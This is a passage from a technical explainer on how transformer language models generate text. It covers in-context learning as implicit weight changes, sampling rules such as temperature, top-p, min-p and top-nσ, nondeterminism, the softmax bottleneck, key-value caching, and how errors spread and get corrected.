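Suppose the rows of W are (1, 2) and (0, 1). With context, the result is 3 × (1, 2) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 7). Changing W by ΔW gives the same result without context. Since (a′ − a)W = (2, 0)W = (2, 4) and |a|² = 2, each row of ΔW is (2, 4) ÷ 2 = (1, 2). The rows of the changed matrix are therefore (2, 4) and (1, 3), and multiplying a = (1, 1) by this matrix gives (3, 7).

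Every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same list of numbers, so ΔW is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of nonzero change. It has no effect on inputs at right angles to a. For instance, multiplying (1, −1) by ΔW gives (1, 2) − (1, 2) = (0, 0).

A full transformer block needs a second correction because the residual stream also carries a′ past the feed-forward step. The version without context therefore has to add a′ − a to the step's output, which it can do by changing a bias. With both corrections, the outputs are identical. The same argument then applies in each layer, using the vectors from the run with context.

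The proof requires that a is not zero and that the feed-forward step starts with a matrix multiplication. (A gated layer has two input matrices, so both would need to change.) The proof places no other restrictions on the attention step, which could even be replaced by a different kind of component, and it holds for any weights, including random ones.

This generality also limits what the result can explain. The formula holds even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so the equivalence is not evidence of learning. The model never computes ΔW, and computing it requires first running attention over the context to get a′. The difference between a′ and a already contains what the model has picked up from the prompt, and the formula doesn't explain why attention produces a useful difference. ΔW also depends on the current token, so reproducing a prompt's effect exactly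 takes a new set of weight changes for every token the model processes.

Some theorists have proposed that in-context learning is a hidden form of gradient descent, the method by which training adjusts weights. Dherin and colleagues show that the successive changes to W can be written as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is true of any sequence of additions. They also show that, for linear attention with specially chosen weights, reading pairs of inputs and outputs has the same effect as one real step of gradient descent toward a line that fits those pairs. This proves that such a network can exist, but it doesn't show that language models work this way.

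The experiments used small transformers trained to fit straight-line relationships, not large language models. In a ten-layer network, changing the weights instead of supplying the context gave the same output to within about one part in a million, which confirms the algebra. The implicit weight changes also resembled those from ordinary training on the same examples. In a one-layer network, a single fixed weight change, fitted to up to 100 inputs, nearly reproduced the context's effect on new inputs. It is unknown whether this would work for a long prompt in a large model.

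### Task vectors and other mechanisms

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues found that a model turns the examples in a few-shot prompt into a task vector, an activation that represents the task. Inserting this vector into a run without examples makes the model perform the task on a new input. The same year, Todd and colleagues found similar vectors, which they called function vectors, in the outputs of certain attention heads.

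Like a task vector, the second correction in Dherin and colleagues' formula is a vector added to the residual stream, and the rank-one change resembles the edits that ROME makes to store a new fact. They suggest that task vectors and ROME both act on the mechanism by which models adapt to context. These resemblances may not go very deep. The exact correction changes with each input, whereas a task vector is useful because the same vector works for many inputs. That reuse is an empirical finding, while the formula is an algebraic identity that holds whatever a model has learned. ROME's edits are also permanent, unlike the implicit rank-one change.

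Task vectors don't explain how the model combines the examples. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced this process in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks. The lower layers build a representation of each example that also reflects the examples before it. The higher layers then combine these representations to identify the task. In the grid experiments, by contrast, the model could do well by copying single steps. Hosseini and colleagues conclude from their mixed results that in-context learning is a collection of strategies and that the prompt's structure determines which one a model uses.

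Experiments with wrong labels also suggest more than one mechanism. Dherin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which randomly labeling the examples did little harm to performance, which suggests that the examples mainly helped the model recognize a task it already knew. Later work found that larger models do learn from deliberately switched labels, which they could not do just by recognizing a familiar task.

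A model may use different strategies on the same task. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, asked models to respond "left" or "right" to four invented words, such as "baf" and "teq", and told them after each response whether they had earned a reward. From time to time, all the correct responses reversed without warning. In some sessions, after a single mistake, models got about 80% of their responses to the next word right, although they had not yet seen that word under the new rule. In others, they relearned the words gradually. People inferred the reversal in a larger share of sessions than the models did.

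When a model inferred the reversal, the change of rule moved its vectors in roughly the same direction whichever word was shown. Zeng and Wang then trained models to have more of this regularity in their higher layers, and the share of sessions in which the models inferred the reversal rose by a factor of 2.7. This gives better evidence than a correlation would that the arrangement of the vectors helps the model adapt, although the extra training may also have changed other things.

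## Turning scores into one chosen token

After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Separate software, the sampler, then uses the scores to pick the next token.

### From a vector to a list of scores

The model first normalizes the vector once more, which Jurafsky and Martin explain is necessary in models that normalize before each attention and feed-forward step. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does for middle layers, to get one logit z_i for each token i. In Llama 3.1 8B, this step turns 4,096 numbers into 128,256. Many models use the embedding table with its rows and columns swapped as the unembedding matrix, which is called weight tying. Training then has to find vectors that work both for taking a token in and for predicting it.

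Without normalization, the toy model from the start of this report gave "8" a probability of 0.73. With RMSNorm, its final vector (2, 1) gives logits of 1.26 and 0.63, and the probability of "8" falls to 0.65. A final vector of (20, 10) would give the same result, so the last layers can make a prediction more certain only by changing the vector's direction.

### Temperature and entropy

Suppose that there are four candidates, A, B, C and D, with logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Before applying softmax, the sampler can divide every logit by a number called the temperature, T:

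p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(z_j ÷ T)

At a temperature of 1, the logits stay as they are. The four exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total of 31.19 gives the probabilities in the middle row:

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Entropy | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.66 bits | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1.37 bits | 2.6 |
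| 2 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.80 bits | 3.5 |

If token A scores one point higher than token B, A is 2.7 times as probable as B at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times at 0.5, and 1.6 times at 2. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the candidates.

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = − sum of p_i × log₂(p_i)

Entropy is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and 2 bits if four tokens share it equally. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would make the choice just as uncertain. At a temperature of 1, choosing among the four candidates is about as uncertain as choosing among 2.6 equally likely ones.

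To choose a token, the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks A if the number is below 0.64, B if it is between 0.64 and 0.88, C if it is between 0.88 and 0.97, and D otherwise. The network determines the lengths of these intervals but does not affect the random number.

The network and the sampler both narrow the choice of token. Probability spread evenly over 128,256 tokens would have an entropy of 17 bits. If the model's own distribution has an entropy of 1.37 bits, equivalent to 2.6 equally likely options, the network has done that narrowing through the competition between candidates described earlier. The sampler then reduces the 2.6 options to a single token. A temperature of 0.5 also narrows the options, from 2.6 to 1.6, without changing the network's logits.

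### Rules for choosing

The simplest rule, greedy choice, always takes the most probable token. Sampling from the full distribution gives more varied text but occasionally picks something absurd. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens in the tail together typically have a few percent of the probability. If the tail's share is 3% at every step, a text of 100 tokens has a 95% chance of containing at least one token from the tail.

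Truncation rules remove unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token that has at least a certain fraction of the top token's probability.
- Top-nσ keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest logit.

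Applied after temperature, they keep these candidates from the example:

| Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A | A | A |
| Top-k, k = 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| Min-p, 0.1 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | A, B | A, B | A, B |

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of A and B add up to 0.88, so top-p also keeps C. After rescaling, the three have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Min-p's threshold is a tenth of A's 0.64, so it keeps C and drops D. For top-nσ, the standard deviation of the four logits is 1.12, so a token needs a logit of at least 1.88.

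Greedy choice needs no random numbers and suits tasks with one right answer. According to Jurafsky and Martin, people rate text as more accurate and coherent, but also more boring and repetitive, when the method favors the most probable words. Top-k is easy to understand, but the right k depends on the context. After "The story begins with", a small k excludes many reasonable words, while after "The capital of France is", a large k admits many wrong ones. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) presents top-p as a remedy because top-p adjusts the number of candidates to the shape of the distribution.

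Min-p also adapts its cutoff, but only to the top token's probability. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) objects that two distributions can have the same top probability but very different levels of uncertainty. For example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 discards all fifty and always picks the top token, although the model gave the others half the total probability.

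Top-p and min-p differ most in how they treat the tail of unlikely tokens, which the four-token example leaves out. Suppose the vocabulary also contains 100,000 tokens with a logit of −12 each. At a temperature of 1, they have 2% of the probability between them, and top-p still keeps only A, B and C. At a temperature of 2, each of them is still very unlikely, but together they have 96%, so top-p has to add about 89,600 of them to reach 0.9. Min-p keeps only the original four, because it compares each token's probability with A's instead of adding up probabilities to reach a total.

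Real distributions behave much like this. In Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, the median number of tokens kept by top-p rose from 2 at temperature 1 to about 90,000 at temperature 2. The median rose from 1 to 14 for min-p and stayed at 1 for top-nσ. Temperature doesn't change which tokens top-nσ keeps, because it scales both the standard deviation of the logits and the distances between them by the same factor.

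If the sampler truncates before applying the temperature, each truncation rule keeps the same tokens as it would at a temperature of 1. The program llama.cpp does this by default, while several others apply the temperature first, so the same settings can produce different text in different programs.

### The dispute over min-p

Min-p became widely known through *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which reported that the method improved both quality and variety, especially at high temperatures. In one example, a sentence about rainbows, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, which falls to 34.4% at a temperature of 3. Top-p still admits words such as "water" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

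On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model Mistral 7B solved 18% with min-p at a temperature of 1.5 and less than 1% with top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, it solved 35% with min-p and 36% with top-p, so the lower temperature was better with either rule. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, it scored 26% with min-p at a temperature of 2 and 6% with top-p. Min-p evidently kept the model giving answers in a usable form, but guessing would score about 25%, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could still reason.

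Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the evidence and rejected the paper's main claims. They made several objections:

- The report of the human evaluation had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling without truncation. In 12 comparisons of min-p with the other methods, only one was still statistically significant after a correction for testing so many.
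- The original analysis had pooled all the settings, including one in which top-p used a poorly chosen value of 0.1.
- In tests on GSM8K with nine models, each in a pretrained and a chat version, min-p did not generally beat the other rules when each rule had the same number of settings to choose from.
- Where another model judged the text, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p. The original paper also reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p.

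In response, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and ran a new human evaluation. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p scored highest in the new evaluation mainly under conditions where all the methods did worse than at lower temperatures. They accept that min-p may help at high temperatures but see little reason to use such temperatures if quality falls.

Two studies from 2026 largely support that view for ordinary settings. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. Without truncation, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, by 17 to 38 percentage points for six models and by at most 10 for the other seven. On the models that lost little, none of four truncation rules clearly improved accuracy at 0.7 or 1.0.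 With only 50 questions per task, the test can't rule out gains of up to 9 points, but the largest measured gain was 3.3.

In La Rosa's truncation tests on fragile models, every rule helped at temperature 1.3, and the best one brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Most of the lost accuracy came from answers that never finished, rather than from more wrong answers. Truncation therefore seems to have kept the text from breaking down without making the model better at the questions.

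Roush and colleagues tested 29 open models, with up to 122 billion parameters, on longer tasks. Three of the researchers also worked on the original min-p paper, but their results most clearly favor top-nσ. At a temperature of 1, a model working as a coding agent fixed 33 to 37 of 100 software issues, whichever rule it used. At a temperature of 2, it fixed none with top-p or top-k and 51 with top-nσ. An invalid command can end such a task, so even a few tokens from the tail can make it fail.

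The researchers also tested whether the size of the candidate set caused the loss of quality. When they chose the set at a temperature of 1 and applied the higher temperature afterwards, min-p kept its quality up to a temperature of 3. Top-p improved only partly, because even at 1 it sometimes admits many unlikely tokens. This is good evidence that most of the damage comes from admitting unlikely tokens, not from choosing more evenly among good ones.

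These scores don't measure how varied the text is, and top-nσ gives up some variety to stay stable at high temperatures. It keeps a median of one candidate, so at more than half of the steps there is only one token to draw. Its text remains coherent at a temperature of 2 partly because the temperature has so little effect, and a user who raises it to get more varied text may be disappointed.

### Settings for ordinary and reasoning models

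Most default temperatures are well below those at which the rules differ. La Rosa found a default of 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's instructions for programmers, as of July 2026. Mistral suggested 0.15 for some of its models. Developers also often combine rules. For example, *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written text, used Google's Gemma 3 12B with a temperature of 1, top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 64. Nguyen and colleagues advise against combining min-p with other such rules because each rule's usual settings are meant for using it alone.

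Reasoning models have more opportunities to go wrong because they produce more tokens. The usage notes for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two open reasoning models from 2025, recommend a temperature of about 0.6. The Qwen3 notes also warn against greedy choice because it can lead to endless repetition.

Tests suggest that such models tolerate temperatures up to 1 with any of the usual rules. Roush and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B programming problems and let it reason for up to 32,000 tokens. At temperatures up to 1, it solved 61% to 64% of the problems with every rule. At 1.3, it solved 51% with top-p and 63% with min-p or top-nσ. La Rosa's main results don't cover extended reasoning, but a brief check also found a drop in accuracy at high temperature. Qwen3-8B was as accurate at 1.3 as at 0.7 when it answered without extended reasoning, but lost 10 points when it reasoned first, though this was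 on only 25 questions.

### Loops

Repetition is the opposite failure to incoherence. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives the example "I see I see". Once a phrase has occurred, it is more likely to come next, and each repetition makes it more likely still. Induction heads, which copy what followed a token earlier in the text, probably contribute to this.

Greedy choice cannot leave such a loop as long as the repeated token has the highest probability. If repeating has a probability of 0.73 and an alternative has 0.27, greedy choice repeats every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 has a 21% chance of repeating five times in a row if the probabilities stay the same. In practice, the probability of repeating can rise with each round, so sampling can also get stuck if it doesn't pick the alternative early.

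Some samplers apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that are already in the text. A strong penalty can make the output worse, because good text has to repeat names and common words, and code repeats a great deal.

### Different answers at temperature 0

The temperature formula divides by the temperature, so it doesn't work at 0. Software instead treats a temperature of 0 as an instruction to always choose the highest-scoring token. With the same prompt and weights, this should always produce the same text, but in practice it sometimes doesn't.

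A forward pass contains billions of additions, and their order can affect the result because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 still gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

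The order can change because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Batch size can affect how the processor divides up the work, so the logits for the same prompt may differ slightly depending on how busy the server is. The difference is usually far too small to matter. But if A has a logit of 3.0001 and B has 3.0000, it can put B ahead, and greedy choice then picks B. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also change which expert runs, which can change the logits much more.

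Reusing the same random numbers doesn't solve the problem for sampling. In the earlier example, a draw just below 0.64 picks A, but if rounding moves the boundary below that draw, the same draw picks B. La Rosa recorded the starting point of the random numbers for every answer, but notes that the runs are still not exactly reproducible because the server handled up to eight requests at once. He also cites Masoudian and colleagues, who ran three models in five programs and found that benchmark scores varied with the program even with greedy choice.

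### What the other scores reveal

The sampler discards almost everything in the list of logits. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple measured how much information about the input the logits contain. They gave a picture to three models that accept images and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They trained probes to predict other facts about the picture from the logits used to choose that word.

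The logits for "Yes" and "No" revealed little besides how much noise the researchers had added to the picture, which also affects how certain the answer should be. The probes could identify much more from the 30 to 40 highest logits. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe that used the top two logits identified the object's color 14% of the time, barely above the 12% expected by chance. With about as many logits as the model has layers, accuracy rose to 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a probe that used the best layer of the residual stream.

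Some questions mention the color, so part of this information is relevant to the answer. But the probes also identified properties the question hadn't mentioned, such as the object's size, and to some extent properties of other objects in the picture. In photographs, a probe could often detect whether a person was present even when the question was about something else.

This matters for privacy because some companies let customers see the top 20 scores for each token. The probes were considerably less accurate when limited to 20 visible scores per answer. The color probe for Qwen3-VL-8B reached at most 48% accuracy, and the photograph probes detected a person at most 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. An attacker would also have to train a probe on pictures whose contents are known. The probes began to do better than chance with 100 examples and improved little beyond about 5,000.

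The researchers did not test whether the model used this information for its answer, but the results show that a one-word answer can leave out a lot of what the network passed to the sampler.

### A narrow vector and a large vocabulary

The final vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so the logits can't take every possible combination of values. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states that a table of logits with one row per prompt has a rank of at most d, the length of the vector, no matter how many prompts it includes. Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same d or fewer basic rows. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

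In an invented model with vectors of two numbers, four tokens have these columns in the unembedding matrix:

- "heads": (0, 1)
- "tails": (0, −1)
- "red": (1, 0)
- "blue": (−1, 0)

Leaving aside normalization, the model can make any of the four tokens the most probable. For example, the vector (0, 3) gives "heads" a logit of 3 and the others 0 or less. But after "The coin came up", "heads" and "tails" should be about equally likely and the colors very unlikely. For any vector (a, b), the logits of "heads" and "tails" are b and −b. They are equal only if both are 0, and then either "red" or "blue" has a logit of at least 0, so the model can't give "heads" and "tails" a high probability at the same time.

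Training can avoid this particular conflict by placing "heads" and "tails" close together. With thousands of dimensions, a model can produce many more distributions, but still not every possible distribution over the whole vocabulary.

It is less clear how much this limits real models. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the rank limit doesn't restrict which token can score highest, so in theory it doesn't affect greedy choice. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite a result by Basri and Jacobs that extends this to the top k logits for reasonable values of k, which cover the tokens that matter most after truncation. But *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which the bottleneck partly restricted what models could express.

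*Lost in Backpropagation* argues that the more serious effect is on training. The comparison with the correct next token produces a correction for every logit, but only d numbers can carry these corrections back to the layers below. In the coin example, suppose the final vector is (0, 0), so that all four tokens have a probability of 0.25. If half of the training examples continue with "heads" and half with "tails", the average correction is +0.25 for each of these and −0.25 for each color. To pass it back, training multiplies each correction by the token's column and adds the results:

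0.25 × (0, 1) + 0.25 × (0, −1) − 0.25 × (1, 0) − 0.25 × (−1, 0) = (0, 0)

The corrections cancel out, so the layers below receive no signal to change, even though all four probabilities are wrong. Complete cancellation is unlikely in a real model, but any part of the correction that can't be represented in d numbers is lost in the same way.

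## Repeating the step until the text is complete

To write more than one token, the software appends each chosen token to the text, runs the network again and samples from the new scores. It stops when it chooses the token that marks the end of a response, or when the text reaches a length limit.

### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

The network can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, because each position's computation within a layer depends only on the outputs of the layer below. Jurafsky and Martin explain that software packs the vectors into one matrix, with a row for each token, and computes the layer for all rows together. The layers still run in order. A prompt of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 lists of logits, but the sampler uses only the last.

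The reply takes longer per token than the prompt because each token must be generated before the network can process it, so every new token needs its own forward pass. For a model with 8 billion two-byte weights, the processor reads about 16 gigabytes from memory to process a single position. This reading often limits speed more than the arithmetic does, which is why servers process several users' requests together.

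Without a key-value cache, the software would have to repeat all earlier work at every step. With the cache, at each step after the first, the model computes a query, key and value for the newest token only and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from memory. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the cache reduces the total number of positions processed from about 625,000 to about 1,500, because each position is processed only once.

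Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and its 32 attention heads per layer share keys and values in groups of four, so each layer stores 8 sets. With vectors of 128 numbers and two bytes per number, one token needs

2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

A text of 100,000 tokens would need about 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the weights themselves. (The original Llama 3 8B can't handle a text that long, but later versions with the same dimensions can.)

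### What one step passes to the next

The software can recompute everything in the cache from the text and the weights, apart from small rounding differences, so the cache is not a private memory that builds up while the model writes. If a server deletes the cache in the middle of a reply, it can run the text through the network again and continue. The outcome of the sampler's random draw is the only thing a step adds that could not be computed from the earlier text. Greedy choice involves no random draw, so a step adds no new information.

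Later positions can still use results that the model never output as text. In the rhyme experiment described earlier, the model had already represented the planned word "fight" at the start of the line, and attention could retrieve it at later positions. The plan would reappear if the software rebuilt the cache.

These internal results can only move upward through the network. Attention in layer 20 reads what layer 19 produced at earlier positions, so a result that first appears in layer 19 can't reach layer 5 at a later position. No later position can read the last layer's output. Only the chosen token returns to the bottom of the network, where it enters as a row of the embedding table and passes through every layer again. A token carries little information, but it lets the model start new computation from a finished result.

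### How the possible texts narrow

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token N)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the text they form has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has about one chance in 38,000 of appearing word for word. A low probability for an exact text is therefore not evidence that the model was uncertain about its content.

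Entropies add up across steps. The four-candidate example in the previous section had an entropy of 1.37 bits, equivalent to about 2.58 equally likely options. If every step were like that, there would be 2.58²⁰, or about 170 million, effective continuations after 20 tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 allows 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token strings, so the model's probabilities have already excluded almost all of them. Each choice divides the number of effective continuations by 2.58, so after ten tokens about 13,000 remain for the other ten.

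Real texts narrow much less evenly. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while reasoning about competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which means the token was practically certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 (about 1 bit, assuming natural logarithms). The uncertain tokens were often words that set the direction of the argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", while the near-certain ones tended to finish a word or a formula.

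To test whether the uncertain tokens mattered more, the researchers gave them a different temperature from the rest. Lowering the temperature only at these tokens hurt the results more than lowering it only at the others. Raising it worked far better at the uncertain tokens than at the others, where it could produce nonsense. The researchers also trained models with rewards, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy to update the weights. This worked about as well as training on all tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model, and scored 8 and 11 points higher on two sets of competition problems for the 32-billion-parameter model. Training on the other 80% gave clearly worse results.

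High entropy alone doesn't show that a choice affects the outcome, since a model may give similar probabilities to "thus" and "so". Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues measured the effect directly in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 write an answer, then went back to each token and tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%. For each alternative, they sampled 30 continuations and recorded the final answers.

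One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia" in its first reasoning step. After that, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. In a math problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

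The share of answers with at least one such abrupt change ranged from 0% on a coin-flip task to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names. The study used only 30 questions per task and a model that is now old, but its finding still explains why the probability of the last token is a poor measure of confidence. An earlier token has already made the answer "Mia Sara" almost certain by the time the model writes it.

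Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may decide what to say only as they write it, but the rhyme experiment shows that this isn't always so. A model could also represent several possible answers at once, and the sampled token would determine which one it continues.

### Narrower choices after post-training

Training after pretraining makes a model's texts much more alike. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this in *LLM Probability Concentration* using the branching factor, the effective number of options per token averaged over a text. In their tests, mainly on Llama models, chat versions had a branching factor 2 to 5 times lower than the pretrained versions. At the start of a reply, the gap could be as large as 12 for the pretrained version and 1.2 for the chat version. If those figures stayed constant for 20 tokens, the pretrained model would have about 4 × 10²¹ effective continuations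 and the chat model about 38.

The branching factor also usually fell as a text got longer, in both kinds of model and even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. It also rose after unexpected news partway through a task, such as an event that made part of a plan impossible. The model's own earlier text therefore seems to narrow its later choices, while unfamiliar material seems to widen them.

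A few opening words may account for part of the effect of post-training. In another experiment, a small chat model supplied a word whenever a large pretrained model was uncertain. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the large model's branching factor then dropped. Yang and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly steers a model toward narrow paths that pretraining already created. This is plausible for the style of a reply, but the experiment gives less reason to believe it of models that have learned new ways to solve problems from rewards.

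Fewer options should also make the sampler's settings matter less. On science questions, switching from cautious to looser sampling lowered the accuracy of the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of the chat version only from 78.5% to 75.9%. But the 8-billion-parameter chat model fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, so post-training doesn't make every model insensitive to these settings.

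### How errors spread

A well-known argument holds that long texts must go wrong. If each step is correct with probability p, then t steps are all correct with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is only 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half:

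H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy allows a much longer task. Both calculations assume that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake, but neither assumption holds in general. A wrong token can make further errors more likely, which causes the formula to overestimate how long a task the model can complete, while corrections cause it to underestimate this.

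*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of how one wrong token leads to others. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer immediately, such as whether a number is prime. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time and answered only 17% of the questions correctly. It then supported its wrong answers with false claims. For instance, it answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When the researchers presented such claims in a separate conversation, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as false. The model was able to reject the claim, but once its answer began with "No", a factorization supporting that answer became a likely continuation.

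Sinha and colleagues separated this effect from the general difficulty of long texts. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. They counted a new total as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of earlier errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is an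 unwanted effect of in-context learning, because a history full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

When Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before each answer, the effect disappeared, even when every earlier total was wrong. Training on rewards may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of errors. Their written reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers, so they may have been less exposed to the errors.

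### When models recover

A model can't delete a token, but it can write a correction, and later text can then depend on the correction instead of the mistake. Reasoning models do this fairly often. Several studies insert an error into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one of them, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), all the models, including those without special training in reasoning, corrected some of the errors, but only DeepSeek-R1 did so without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

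Ordinary models seem able to make many more corrections than they usually do. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports how accuracy changed when researchers added the word "Wait" after an error:

| Model | Without "Wait" | With "Wait" | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 12% | 87% | 84% (reasoning on) |

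Adding one token closed nearly the whole gap without changing the weights. This suggests that reasoning models do better on this test largely because they are more likely to start a correction. But the test deliberately uses texts with errors, so these figures don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

Models find it harder to recover from a mistake as the mistaken text gets longer. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily when models had to continue from longer pieces of a failed attempt. Training models to continue from such failures made the decline much slower, but the models then benefited slightly less from a correct beginning.

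*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that asking a model to review its finished answer without outside feedback doesn't consistently improve accuracy and can lower it. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model corrected 17%, possibly because it had only the harder errors left to correct. A failed software test or a search result should be more useful than a second look at the same text, because it gives the model information that the text lacks.

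*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites 2025 work by Laban and colleagues in which models that made a mistake in a conversation did not recover. Starting a new conversation can help because it removes the mistaken text from the context.

### Written reasoning as computation and memory

A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. Writing intermediate results allows longer sequences, because later passes can build on them. If a model writes 100 tokens before its answer, one chain of computation can pass through the layers 101 times. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model can write 21, use it to compute 42, and then use 42 to compute 49. The text also serves as memory, since attention can look up the 21 from any later position and in every layer.

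Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that makes the limit more precise. If widely held conjectures in the theory of computation are true, a transformer with limited numerical precision can't solve certain problems in one pass once the inputs are large enough. One example is deciding whether a series of flights connects two cities. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the error rate fell to zero on one of their three sets of questions, to at most 10% on another and to at most 30% on the flight questions. But when an answer was still wrong, the written steps usually contained claims that the model could identify as false.

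Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers models could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, managed no more than six. With it, DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The experiment shows that written reasoning helps in practice, but it doesn't test the theoretical limit, because a network could in principle add many numbers in parallel.

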